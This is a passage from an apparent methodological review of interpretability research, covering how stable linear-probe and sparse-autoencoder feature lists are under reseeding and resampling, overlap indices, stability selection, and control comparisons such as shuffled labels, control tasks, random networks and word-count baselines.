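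| Check | What changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | The random starting weights and the order of the examples | Any dependence on the data; for many probes, nothing changes at all |
| Bootstrap resample | Which examples from one dataset train the probe, and how often each one appears | Flaws that all the examples share, such as a topic that always accompanies the label |
| Held-out split | Which part of the dataset trains the probe | The same shared flaws |
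| Regularisation strength | The size of the penalty, and so the length of the list | An arbitrary choice between twins, which the same data may settle the same way at every strength |
| Prompt wording | The text around each example | Whatever all the wordings have in common |
| Layer | The place in the network where the probe reads | Changes in the list itself, since different layers have different units |

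### Why a new seed can test nothing

A new seed has no effect on a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, provided that the solver runs to the end. The log loss is convex, which means that its value at the midpoint between two weight vectors is never above the average of its values at the two. Suppose that two different vectors, w and w′, both reached the lowest total loss. The penalty at their midpoint is smaller than the average of their penalties, because

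‖(w + w′)/2‖² = ½‖w‖² + ½‖w′‖² − ¼‖w − w′‖²

If two different weight vectors both minimized the total loss, their midpoint would have a lower loss than either, which is a contradiction. The loss therefore has only one minimum, and training reaches it from every seed. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, stop their solver only when no coordinate of the gradient exceeds 10⁻⁶. Training with ten seeds would give them the same probe ten times, which would be evidence that the solver works but not evidence about the features.

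The random seed affects the probe when the fit has no penalty or stops early. With fewer training examples than dimensions, some weight vector almost always separates the classes perfectly. Doubling its weights always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum, and the result depends on where training starts and when it stops. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes of this kind on 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions. An early run without a fixed seed produced false jumps, between 0.28 and 0.38, in the average similarity of the probes' directions. Fixing the seed removed the jumps by making the result repeatable, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary.

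*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) also includes a seed check. Its probes identify the understood subject of a verb (in "John promised Mary to leave", the one who leaves is John). They were trained for a fixed 100 passes with no penalty, so the seed could affect the result. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of the accuracy was at most 0.064, or about three of the 48 test items. This is evidence that the accuracy is steady, but the three probes could still have reached it with different weights.

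### Steady accuracy with unsteady weights

On a small dataset, different probe weights can give the same training accuracy. With 64 training activations in 2,048 dimensions, at least 1,984 independent directions are perpendicular to all the activations, and adding any amount of any of these directions to the weights leaves every training prediction unchanged. An L2 penalty makes the fit unique by setting the weights' components along these directions to zero, but a new sample of examples has different perpendicular directions, so the fitted weights change.

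Mehrafarin and Konstas measured how much a probe changes under resampling on much larger datasets, using internal states from two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied a state from a run in which the model reasons step by step into a run in which it answers at once, and labelled the state by whether the answer was right. They trained L2-penalised probes to predict this label, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models, or 150 in all. They fitted each probe five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the questions. They split by question because states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, and near copies on both sides of a split would make any result look reproducible.

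The AUC hardly varied across the five parts, with a median standard deviation of 0.011. For each probe, they also computed the cosine similarity of the least similar pair among its five weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen. It was 0.99 in both models for the difference between the class means and for the pattern. The algebra of filters and patterns predicts this difference in similarity, because the class means do not depend on how the probe cancels noise.

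The weights also differed greatly in direction from the pattern, with a median cosine of 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. These values are still well above chance, since two random directions in LLaMA's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016. But a researcher who ranks units by weight would be using a quite different vector from one who ranks them by mean difference.

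The figure of 0.82 probably understates the instability, because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their questions. But some of the variation may come from differences in penalty strength, which was chosen separately for each fit from a range between 10⁻⁴ and 10³.

A probe can have a direction that most people would call stable while its list of the 50 largest weights mostly changes between resamples. As a rough guide, if the entries of two weight vectors over 2,048 units follow a normal distribution, vectors with a cosine of 0.99 share about 43 of the units on their top-50 lists. At 0.9 they share about 28, and at 0.8 only about 19, which is a Jaccard overlap of 0.24. The lists overlap more if a few units have much larger weights than the rest.

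### Bootstrap tests of the moral probes

A bootstrap resample is a dataset of the same size as the original, made by drawing examples from it with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. Reblitz-Richardson used bootstrap resamples to test probes for the six "foundations" of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into categories such as care and fairness. Each probe separates 32 sentences about one foundation from 32 matched neutral sentences, using the activations of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. Reblitz-Richardson refitted the probe for each foundation and each of the 16 layers on 200 resamples of the sentence pairs. A probe's direction counted as stable if the refitted directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the direction fitted on the full data.

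The probes were nearly perfect from the first layer on, with a minimum accuracy of 87.5 percent, although the test sets had only 8 to 16 examples. But in the first six layers, the average cosine was between 0.74 and 0.80, so most directions failed the test. From the seventh layer on, all but one passed. In a larger model of the same family, 110 of the 192 combinations of foundation and layer passed, and the others had cosines between 0.72 and 0.80.

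Comparing each resampled direction with the full-data direction is a more lenient test than comparing the resampled directions with one another. If two resampled directions each have a cosine of 0.8 with the full-data direction and differ from it in unrelated ways, their cosine with each other is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The bootstrap also doesn't test what would happen with different sentences, because every resample draws on the same 32 pairs. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists wrote and validated independently. Directions computed from the class means of the two datasets had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, depending on the foundation. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines as evidence that the directions reflect the model and not one dataset. The vignettes provided only five scenarios per foundation, so sampling noise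 must explain part of the low similarity. Still, lists of top units from the two datasets would overlap very little.

The probe weights in this study had cosines of 0.67 to 0.72 with the class-mean difference, higher than in Mehrafarin and Konstas, probably because training was short. If the classes have equal size and the weights start near zero, the first gradient points along the class-mean difference, and the probe learns to cancel noise only in later steps.

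### Changing the prompt, the layer or the network

Tests that vary the prompt usually compare scores. Lu and colleagues found that probes recover the understood subject more often than the models' own answers do, and that a readout through the model's output layer falls in between. With a third prompt format, the same order held in five of the seven models. In the other two, the readout fell to the level of the model's answers or just below. The test shows how far the gap between probe and model depends on the prompt, but it doesn't compare the units that the probe relies on.

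Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes that separate true statements from false ones. Because the chat format shifts a probe's absolute scores, they reported differences between groups of statements. They also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model until it showed broadly harmful behaviour, then retrained the probe. The new truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the old one. Both probes still showed that fine-tuning had moved false statements toward the true side, and the old probe measured a shift at least as large as the new one did. So a conclusion drawn from a probe can hold even when the probe's direction changes a lot, though a list of the old probe's top units would be out of date.

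Layers are harder to compare because their units differ. Mehrafarin and Konstas got nearly the same average AUC from layers 29 and 31 of LLaMA (0.836 and 0.838), so the label is accessible in both layers. To compare SAE latents from two layers, a researcher first has to match them, and the matches are uncertain.

### Stability selection

Resampling can also produce the list in the first place. In 2010 the statisticians Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed stability selection, which keeps only the features that an L1 model selects again and again:

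1. Choose a range of penalty strengths and a selection threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.
2. Draw half of the training examples at random, without replacement.
3. Fit the L1 model to this half at each penalty strength, and record which features get a non-zero weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically 100.
5. For each feature and each strength, compute the share of the repetitions that selected the feature.
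6. Keep every feature whose highest share over the range reaches π.

A randomised version also multiplies each feature's penalty by a random factor of at least 1 in every fit. A feature is then selected consistently only if it is still chosen when its penalty is larger than those of competing features.

The procedure comes with a bound on mistakes. Let p be the number of candidate features, q the average number that the model selects from one half of the data across the range of strengths, and V the number of irrelevant features in the final list. Then, on average,

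V ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With 16,384 latents, q = 50 and π = 0.9, the bound is 2,500 / (0.8 × 16,384), or about 0.2 false entries. With only the 116 latents that passed Xie and Al-Moubayed's filters, the bound rises to about 27, which is too high to be useful for a list of 50.

The bound assumes that the model is equally likely to select each irrelevant feature and that it does better than random guessing. The first assumption is doubtful for SAE latents, because they differ greatly in how often they fire and how strongly they correlate with relevant ones. "Irrelevant" here means that a feature adds nothing to the prediction of the label, so a suppressor counts as relevant, and the procedure will keep it whether or not the network uses it.

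Near-identical units cause the opposite problem. If the model picks one of two such units at random in every fit, each has a selection share of about 0.5. Both miss the threshold, and the list omits a signal that was present in every fit. One remedy is to group strongly correlated units first and count a group as selected whenever the model picks any of its members.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, applied the randomised version to scGPT, a model trained on the gene activity of single cells, to predict which pairs of genes regulate each other. The features were geometric descriptors of each gene pair rather than activations. One example is the distance between the two genes along the curved surface that the model's gene vectors form. The selected descriptors raised the AUC by 0.074 over the baseline, and the gain was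 positive in all 72 combinations of seed, tissue, data split and layer. The seeds control which genes enter the sample and how they divide into training and test sets, so changing them is a form of resampling.

Across seeds, the selected sets had a Jaccard overlap of 0.65, and descriptors selected more than once always had the same sign. Kendiukhov calls the selection highly reproducible. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.65 means that they share about 79 percent of their entries. How strong this evidence is depends on how many descriptors were available, because two random sets of six out of ten have an average overlap of about 0.43.

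### Correcting the overlap for chance

Ludmila Kuncheva proposed an index in 2007 that takes the size of the pool into account. For two lists of k features from a pool of n that share r, it is

I = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

The numerator is the overlap above chance, and the denominator is the numerator's largest possible value. Identical lists score 1, and random lists score 0 on average. The two top-50 lists from the earlier example, which share 20 entries, score 0.37 if the pool has 1,000 features and −0.05 if it has 116. For more than two runs, one averages the index over all pairs.

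Kuncheva's index needs lists of equal length, and an L1 probe rarely produces them. In 2018, Sarah Nogueira, Konstantinos Sechidis and Gavin Brown published a version for M lists of any length. Let p_f be the share of the lists that contain feature f, and let k̄ be the average length. Then

Φ = 1 − [ (1/n) Σ_f (M/(M−1)) p_f (1 − p_f) ] / [ (k̄/n)(1 − k̄/n) ]

The numerator of the fraction is the average variance of a feature's selection from run to run, which is zero if each feature is always or never on the list. The denominator is the variance that random lists of the same average length would have. If all the lists have the same length, Φ equals the average of Kuncheva's index. Neither index accounts for twins, so two lists of 50 from a pool of 1,000 would score 0.47 if they shared 25 entries and the other 25 on each list were twins of each other.

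Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes*, show how much the choice of selector matters. They predicted opioid use disorder from the health records of 11.8 million patients with opioid prescriptions. The features are 1,908 diagnosis codes, not activations, but one of the selectors is elastic-net logistic regression, which many probes also use. They drew bootstrap resamples of the training data and compared the top 100 codes. The last two columns below are calculated from their Jaccard values.

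| Selector | Jaccard | Shared codes out of 100 | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, by size of weight | 0.689 | about 82 | 0.81 |
| Decision trees, by SHAP value | 0.765 | about 87 | 0.86 |
| Enrichment (difference between group means) | 0.950 | about 97 | 0.97 |
| Size of the gradient before training | 0.983 | about 99 | 0.99 |

The elastic net also varied most from one pair of resamples to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.085. Ding and colleagues attribute this to competition between correlated codes. The L2 part of the penalty should spread weight across such codes, so the result suggests that it makes the choice among them less arbitrary, but not completely stable. The difference between group means was much more stable, as the class-mean direction was for Mehrafarin and Konstas.

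The gradient method's near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the method mostly finds common codes, which remain common in any resample. It adds up the absolute gradients of an untrained model, which initially predicts the disorder's overall rate for every patient. If the rate in the training records matches this prediction, a code's total is proportional to the sum of its mean in patients with the disorder and its mean in patients without it. A code that is equally common in both groups can therefore rank near the top, and the method would return a similar list for many other diseases.

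The stability of a list also did not predict how useful it was. Ding and colleagues trained new models on the top 500 codes from each method and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model finds rare cases. The gradient method's list did best with a transformer, at 0.291 against 0.216 for the elastic net's, but the elastic net's list did best with a plain logistic regression, at 0.066 against at most 0.047 for the others.

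### When the candidate features change as well

All the checks so far assume a fixed pool of candidates. If the candidates are SAE latents, the pool depends on the random seed used to train the SAE, so even a probe that works perfectly can return a different list when the SAE is retrained with a new seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations of the language model GPT-2, in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if some latent there had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other SAEs, but about 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of them, and about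 10 percent in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced this last group only to about 8 percent of latents.

Dictionary size (the number of latents in the SAE) had no consistent effect. The table gives the share of unstable latents for four of the nine model-layer combinations that Gerasimov and colleagues tested.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
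| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The SAE's design also mattered. SAEs with an L1 penalty, the standard form described earlier, had fewer than 1 percent unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that larger dictionaries add new features while keeping most of the old ones. In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, about 70 percent of the latents in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents, so a latent is more likely to reappear in a larger SAE than in one trained on different text.

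Unstable latents are mostly minor. They fire on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents. Automatic descriptions mention a substring for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones. A filter for latents that fire on enough examples, like Xie and Al-Moubayed's, probably removes many unstable latents. Probes for spelling, including the first-letter probes that Karvonen and colleagues treat as ground truth, are likely to be more affected by this instability, because unstable latents more often respond to this kind of surface pattern.

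Individual unstable latents rarely come back, but together they cover a region of activation space that does. Gerasimov and colleagues computed the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one SAE and found that these also described the unstable latents of the other SAEs accurately. To show how this can happen, they built synthetic activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 were generic and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of axes describe the same plane equally well, and each seed produced a different set.

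In the real SAEs, the shared region was large. The unstable latents spread over an effective 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random region of that size would capture about 60 percent of an arbitrary vector's squared length. Finding the same region again is therefore weaker evidence than a match between small subspaces would be.

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) also shows how much can depend on the choice of axes. Its measure splits the coordinates of a representation into random halves and checks whether both halves rank the distances between inputs in the same way. Rotating one representation into its principal axes cut the agreement from 0.903 to almost zero, although the rotation left every distance in the full representation unchanged. A list of units also depends on the axes. A probe on raw activations has the same direction w whichever SAE is used to describe it,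 but its coefficients w · dᵢ change with every new dictionary. It is therefore safer to compare the direction and the subspace spanned by the listed latents across seeds than to compare the latents' index numbers.

Matching directions is not always enough, because two latents can point the same way but fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched latents between SAEs of image models and found that ablating the match reproduced the effect of ablating the original for 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size.

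### Which checks a list should pass, and which cut-offs are conventions

A reference list of features should reappear when a researcher repeats the whole procedure, including the scaling, the filters and the choice of penalty, on new samples of independent items. The items should be whole questions, documents or patients, because tokens from the same text are near copies of one another. Splitting the data into two halves is a stricter test than cross-validation because the halves share no examples. Researchers should compare the lists as well as the accuracy, correct the overlap for the number of candidate features, and count near-duplicate features as one. If the features are SAE latents, the comparison should also include SAEs trained with different seeds. Of these checks, only a second dataset written by other people can expose a flaw in the wording or topics of the first. A list that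 passes every check may still describe something other than the concept. In Kendiukhov, loop-like structures among the gene vectors survived bootstrap tests in all 12 layers but vanished in a control that rewired the connections between neighbouring genes.

The cut-offs for sufficient agreement are still conventions. Gerasimov and colleagues use 0.7 as the cosine for a match and 5 and 95 percent as the limits for unstable and stable latents. When they raised the cosine, the share of stable latents fell for every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Li counts an ablation as reproduced if the squared error is at most a quarter of the original effect. In one setting, 7.5 percent of pairs pass at a limit of 0.1, 12 percent at 0.25, and 16 percent at 0.5. Both report results at several cut-offs, so readers can apply their own.

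The 0.8 threshold in the moral-knowledge study has no deeper basis, and Reblitz-Richardson lowered it to 0.7 for a second set of probes, on moral dilemmas, because each had only 16 training pairs. At 0.7, 239 of 240 directions passed. But small samples tend to give noisy directions, and a lower threshold lets more of them pass. Under the normal approximation used above, two weight vectors with a cosine of 0.7 share about 14 of their top 50 units, compared with 19 at 0.8.

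## Control comparisons of whether the list is specific to its concept

A method can return the same list of features on every resample even when the list has little to do with its concept. The gradient method that Ding and colleagues tried on health records almost always returned the same diagnosis codes, because it mostly picked common ones. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They traced which features raise the score of a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews. The most informative feature appeared for 87 of 100 prompts and fired almost equally strongly on positive and negative reviews, so they conclude that it responds to the style of film reviews and not to their sentiment. The same feature was prominent for their toxicity probe, where they describe it as a detector of expletives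 and slurs, so at least one of the two descriptions must be wrong or incomplete.

### Overlap within a concept and between concepts

To catch such features, a researcher needs lists for at least two concepts, with several resamples of each. Distinctiveness is then

D = (average overlap between lists for the same concept) − (average overlap between lists for different concepts)

Suppose that three bootstrap resamples for each of two concepts give these lists of five numbered features:

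| Resample | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 7, 8, 10 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 7, 9, 10 |

Any two lists for the same concept share four of their six distinct features, a Jaccard overlap of 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Any list for A shares only features 1 and 2 with any list for B, an overlap of 2/8 = 0.25. So D is 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42, and features 1 and 2 are the most likely to be generic.

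A permutation test checks whether a D this large could arise by chance. It pools the six lists, divides them into two groups of three in each of the ten possible ways, and recomputes D each time. The true grouping gives 0.42 and each of the other nine gives −0.05, so the p-value is 1/10, the lowest possible with three lists per concept. The lowest possible p-value would be 0.03 with four lists per concept, which allow 35 groupings, and 0.008 with five, which allow 126.

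D can't exceed the overlap within a concept, so near-duplicate features that swap places between resamples lower it even if the two concepts share nothing. Researchers should therefore report both averages as well as the difference. Resamples of one dataset also draw on the same texts, so a low p-value may only mean that the two datasets differ. A stricter version of the test uses several independently written datasets for each concept, compares lists only across datasets, and permutes whole datasets.

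Even then, D does not detect a confound that affects only one concept. Palit and colleagues trained a reasoning probe to separate questions that need several steps from questions that need one remembered fact, drawing each kind from a different question set. One feature appeared for 71 reasoning prompts and for none of the others. It fires on phrases that offer a choice, such as "formal or casual". This feature would raise D even though it marks the format of a question. Researchers need other controls to rule out such confounds.

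### Shuffled labels

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. Accuracy on held-out examples should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information has probably leaked between the training and test examples.

Shuffling labels within groups is more informative. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict whether a state copied from a step-by-step run leads to a right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by reading the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate. The real probes beat these controls on all 50 combinations of task and model at their main layers, by an average of 0.284 AUC for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so position alone does not explain their performance. *Represented but misread*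 (2026), which studies whether models represent a text's authorship, also shuffles labels within each group of texts from one source, and it tests on groups that the probe has never seen.

Shuffled labels are also useful for lists, particularly lists ranked by mean difference. With n examples per class, a latent with standard deviation σ shows a difference of about σ√(2/n) by chance. For n = 500, that is 0.32 for a latent with σ = 5. A latent with σ = 0.5 and a real difference of 0.2 would often rank below a latent with σ = 5 and no real difference, although 0.2 is six times the chance level for σ = 0.5. Repeating the selection on many shuffled copies of the labels gives a chance range for each latent, and the researcher can drop latents whose difference under the real labels falls within that range.

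### Control tasks

Probes can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task that gives every distinct word a random tag and keeps it for all occurrences of that word. The activations can't contain a reason for the tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Their probes read the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

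| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer was no better than the linear probe at predicting parts of speech, but it was much better at memorising random tags. Even the linear probe learned most of them. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because the first layer makes the word's identity easier to read.

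*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but calls the control task with random tags unnatural. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task simply memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method reached 74 percent on the control task. This made it the worst method by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper explains that the representation may itself help with the control task, so random tags do not guarantee that the task measures the probe alone. Barez and colleagues still include control tasks in their 2026 survey, but they take low selectivity only as a sign that one can't tell what the probe has exploited.

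The main use of a control task for a feature list is to find latents that detect single words. If the list for "noun" shares many latents with the list for a random grouping of the same words, the shared latents identify individual words and don't represent grammar.

### Untrained networks and random features

Like the untrained digit network that Alain and Bengio probed, a language model with random weights still passes on information about its input. Karvonen and colleagues probed Pythia-1B and got 84 percent accuracy before the model was trained and 94 percent after. Most of the probe's accuracy on the trained model therefore doesn't depend on the model's training. Comparing the trained and untrained models rules out features that come from the input words and the architecture alone.

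Descriptions of latents don't reliably pass this test. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when it fires. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for these predictions when SAEs were trained on trained and randomised versions of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The scores fell to near chance only when random vectors replaced the input words. Gerasimov and colleagues also got high scores on a random GPT-2, but its latents did not reappear when they retrained the SAE with another seed, so a readable description is weaker evidence than reproducibility.

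Other methods do separate the two cases. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for 175 features in the raw dimensions of activations and counts a feature as found if it scores at least 0.75. It found none in random versions of two models and 11 in a random version of a third, Mistral 7B. It attributes those 11 to similarities between input words that survive random layers.

Comparing the chosen features with random sets of the same size tests whether they do better than randomly chosen features would. In Palit and colleagues' study, the features that best predicted a probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. This is a weak comparison, since most features in a large dictionary rarely fire on a given text. A fairer control matches the random features to the chosen ones by how often they fire, or at least by layer, as *Automatically Interpreting Attribution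 Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) does in its interventions.

As another control, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays at or near its random starting values. The fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better at sparse probing with one latent in only 21. Each comparison used only three seeds, so there may be real differences in some of the other nine.

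### Word counts

A classifier that only counts words or short phrases has no access to the network. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's list may consist of word detectors. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests to language models in *False Sense of Security*. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on data like their training data. Classifiers based on counts of words and word pairs reached 84 to 100 percent, mostly above 95.

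Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two classifiers use the same cues, so Wang and colleagues tested which cues the probes used. They replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, and the probes still flagged most of the requests as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 percent of the requests as harmless. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as one about killing a Python process, so they evidently relied on both phrasing and trigger words.

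Other probes beat the word counts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a user's request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79 percent of the time, against about 62 percent for word counts, phrase counts and sentence embeddings. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports a clear advantage for its probe. The control is most informative when the test set separates the wording from the concept, as the 220 requests do.

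Paired examples do not always isolate the concept. Palit and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on toxic sentences and detoxified versions of them. This pairing keeps the probe from relying on topical keywords, as they argue, but detoxifying removes the offensive words, so those words still separate the two classes. Two first-layer features that fire on insults and expletives, each present in about half of the prompts, shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points.

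### Probes for neighbouring concepts

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately built probes that learn an object's surroundings instead of the object. For each of 148 objects, such as "horse", they first trained a normal probe on ResNet-50 activations from 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran this probe on more images without the object until it had produced 50 false positives, and trained a new probe to pick these out. The new horse probe was therefore trained without any images of horses. Averaged over all objects, the new probes were still 74 percent accurate at detecting the objects, compared with 81 percent for the normal probes and 50 percent for guessing.

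The two probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the normal probes for "sink" and "toilet". Subtracting the false-positive direction from the normal probe for "car" made vegetation and road much less prominent in images generated to match the probe. Difference-of-means probes gave almost the same images as normal probes, so they have the same problem.

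These numbers probably overstate how much the normal probes depend on the surroundings. The false positives are images that score high on the normal probe, so a probe trained on them partly copies the normal probe's direction, including any part that represents the object itself. For example, a donkey misclassified as a horse also has legs and a mane. Even so, the experiment shows that 74 percent accuracy is possible without training on any examples of the concept.

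A better-controlled comparison uses texts in which several concepts vary separately. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 382,000 training sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained a probe for each value, such as "past tense" or "science", on the activations of two language models. Each probe detected its own concept accurately and was at chance on the others. They then increased the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain. The probes' agreement with the true labels held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and remained higher than that of the sparse autoencoders up to 0.9.

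The SAE latents looked specific too, in that most were sensitive to only one concept, although a concept was typically spread over about ten latents. But when Mueller and colleagues raised the latent most correlated with one concept to five times its maximum, other concepts changed as well. They measured selectivity here as the change in the target concept divided by the summed changes in all the others. The mean was between 0.25 and 0.84 in every combination of model, SAE type and correlation that they report, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. A single side effect could still be small, because the sum covers seven to nine other values. Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). Latents can therefore act without interfering with each other even if each changes several concepts, which is why Mueller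 and colleagues consider a lack of overlap insufficient evidence that two mechanisms are independent.

### When overlap is a fault

Palit and colleagues compared the features that contributed to the scores of probes for two closely related concepts, truthfulness and reasoning. To trace these features, they replaced parts of the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose sparse features reproduce the computation of the model's layers. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets of features stayed below 0.07. It was highest when both probes read early layers (up to about the seventh) or both read late ones (from about the sixteenth), and almost zero when one read an early layer and the other a late one. By the final layers, fewer than 40 features belonged to both sets, about 460 only to reasoning and about 250 only to truthfulness.

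The overlaps below 0.07 between concepts are strong evidence for separate lists only if the overlaps within each concept are much higher, which is the comparison D makes. Palit and colleagues say that the overlaps within a concept are in the same low range. If so, D is near zero, because the features vary so much from prompt to prompt that even two reasoning prompts share few. The features that recur across prompts are the evidence for a stable core, and comparing the cores of different concepts would be more informative. Palit and colleagues also report that their four probe directions are almost perpendicular, but they had removed the shared components first.

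A few features appeared for several concepts with opposite signs. One lowers the toxicity score and raises the reasoning score, and two others lower toxicity and raise truthfulness. Palit and colleagues suggest that these features respond to neutral, analytic or factual prose. Comparing lists ranked by absolute weight would count these features as ordinary overlap, so researchers should compare signs as well.

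Overlap reflects real structure when one concept implies another or both depend on a third. For example, being a politician implies being a person, but the two probes should share few features if the negative examples for "politician" are other people. If the overlap is real, each shared feature should still fire differently on positive and negative examples of both concepts in new data where the concepts vary independently and the texts have a different format.

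Overlap is a fault when the shared features come from the datasets or the method. Typical signs are that the features also appear for unrelated concepts or shuffled labels, or that they fire equally on positive and negative examples, like the film-review feature. Equal firing doesn't prove a fault, because a suppressor also fires equally on both and the probe may need it.

Overlap is also a poor measure of similarity in meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) edited texts in controlled ways and found that the change in the set of active latents did not match how much the meaning changed for a human reader.

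### Two benchmark scores that use probes as the reference

Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark suite turns specificity into scores for SAEs, with probes as the judges. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so the probe learns gender as well as profession. Another probe, trained on gender, selects the n latents that contribute most to its score. After setting these latents to zero, they test the biased probe on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses:

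SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If these are 65, 80 and 95 percent, the score is 0.5, because the ablation closed half the gap between A_base and A_oracle.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with any set of classes and closely resembles D. It trains one probe per class, removes the latents selected for one class at a time, and records how much accuracy each probe loses:

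TPP = (average loss of the targeted probe) − (average loss of the other probes)

If removing the latents for "nurse" lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 30 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, the score is 0.28. Both scores use the probes to select the latents and again to judge the result, so an SAE can score lower because it does not reproduce a probe's mistakes.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited these scores together with four others. One test scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so that any variation was noise. A selection of the results:

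| Score | Mean | Variation between seeds | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
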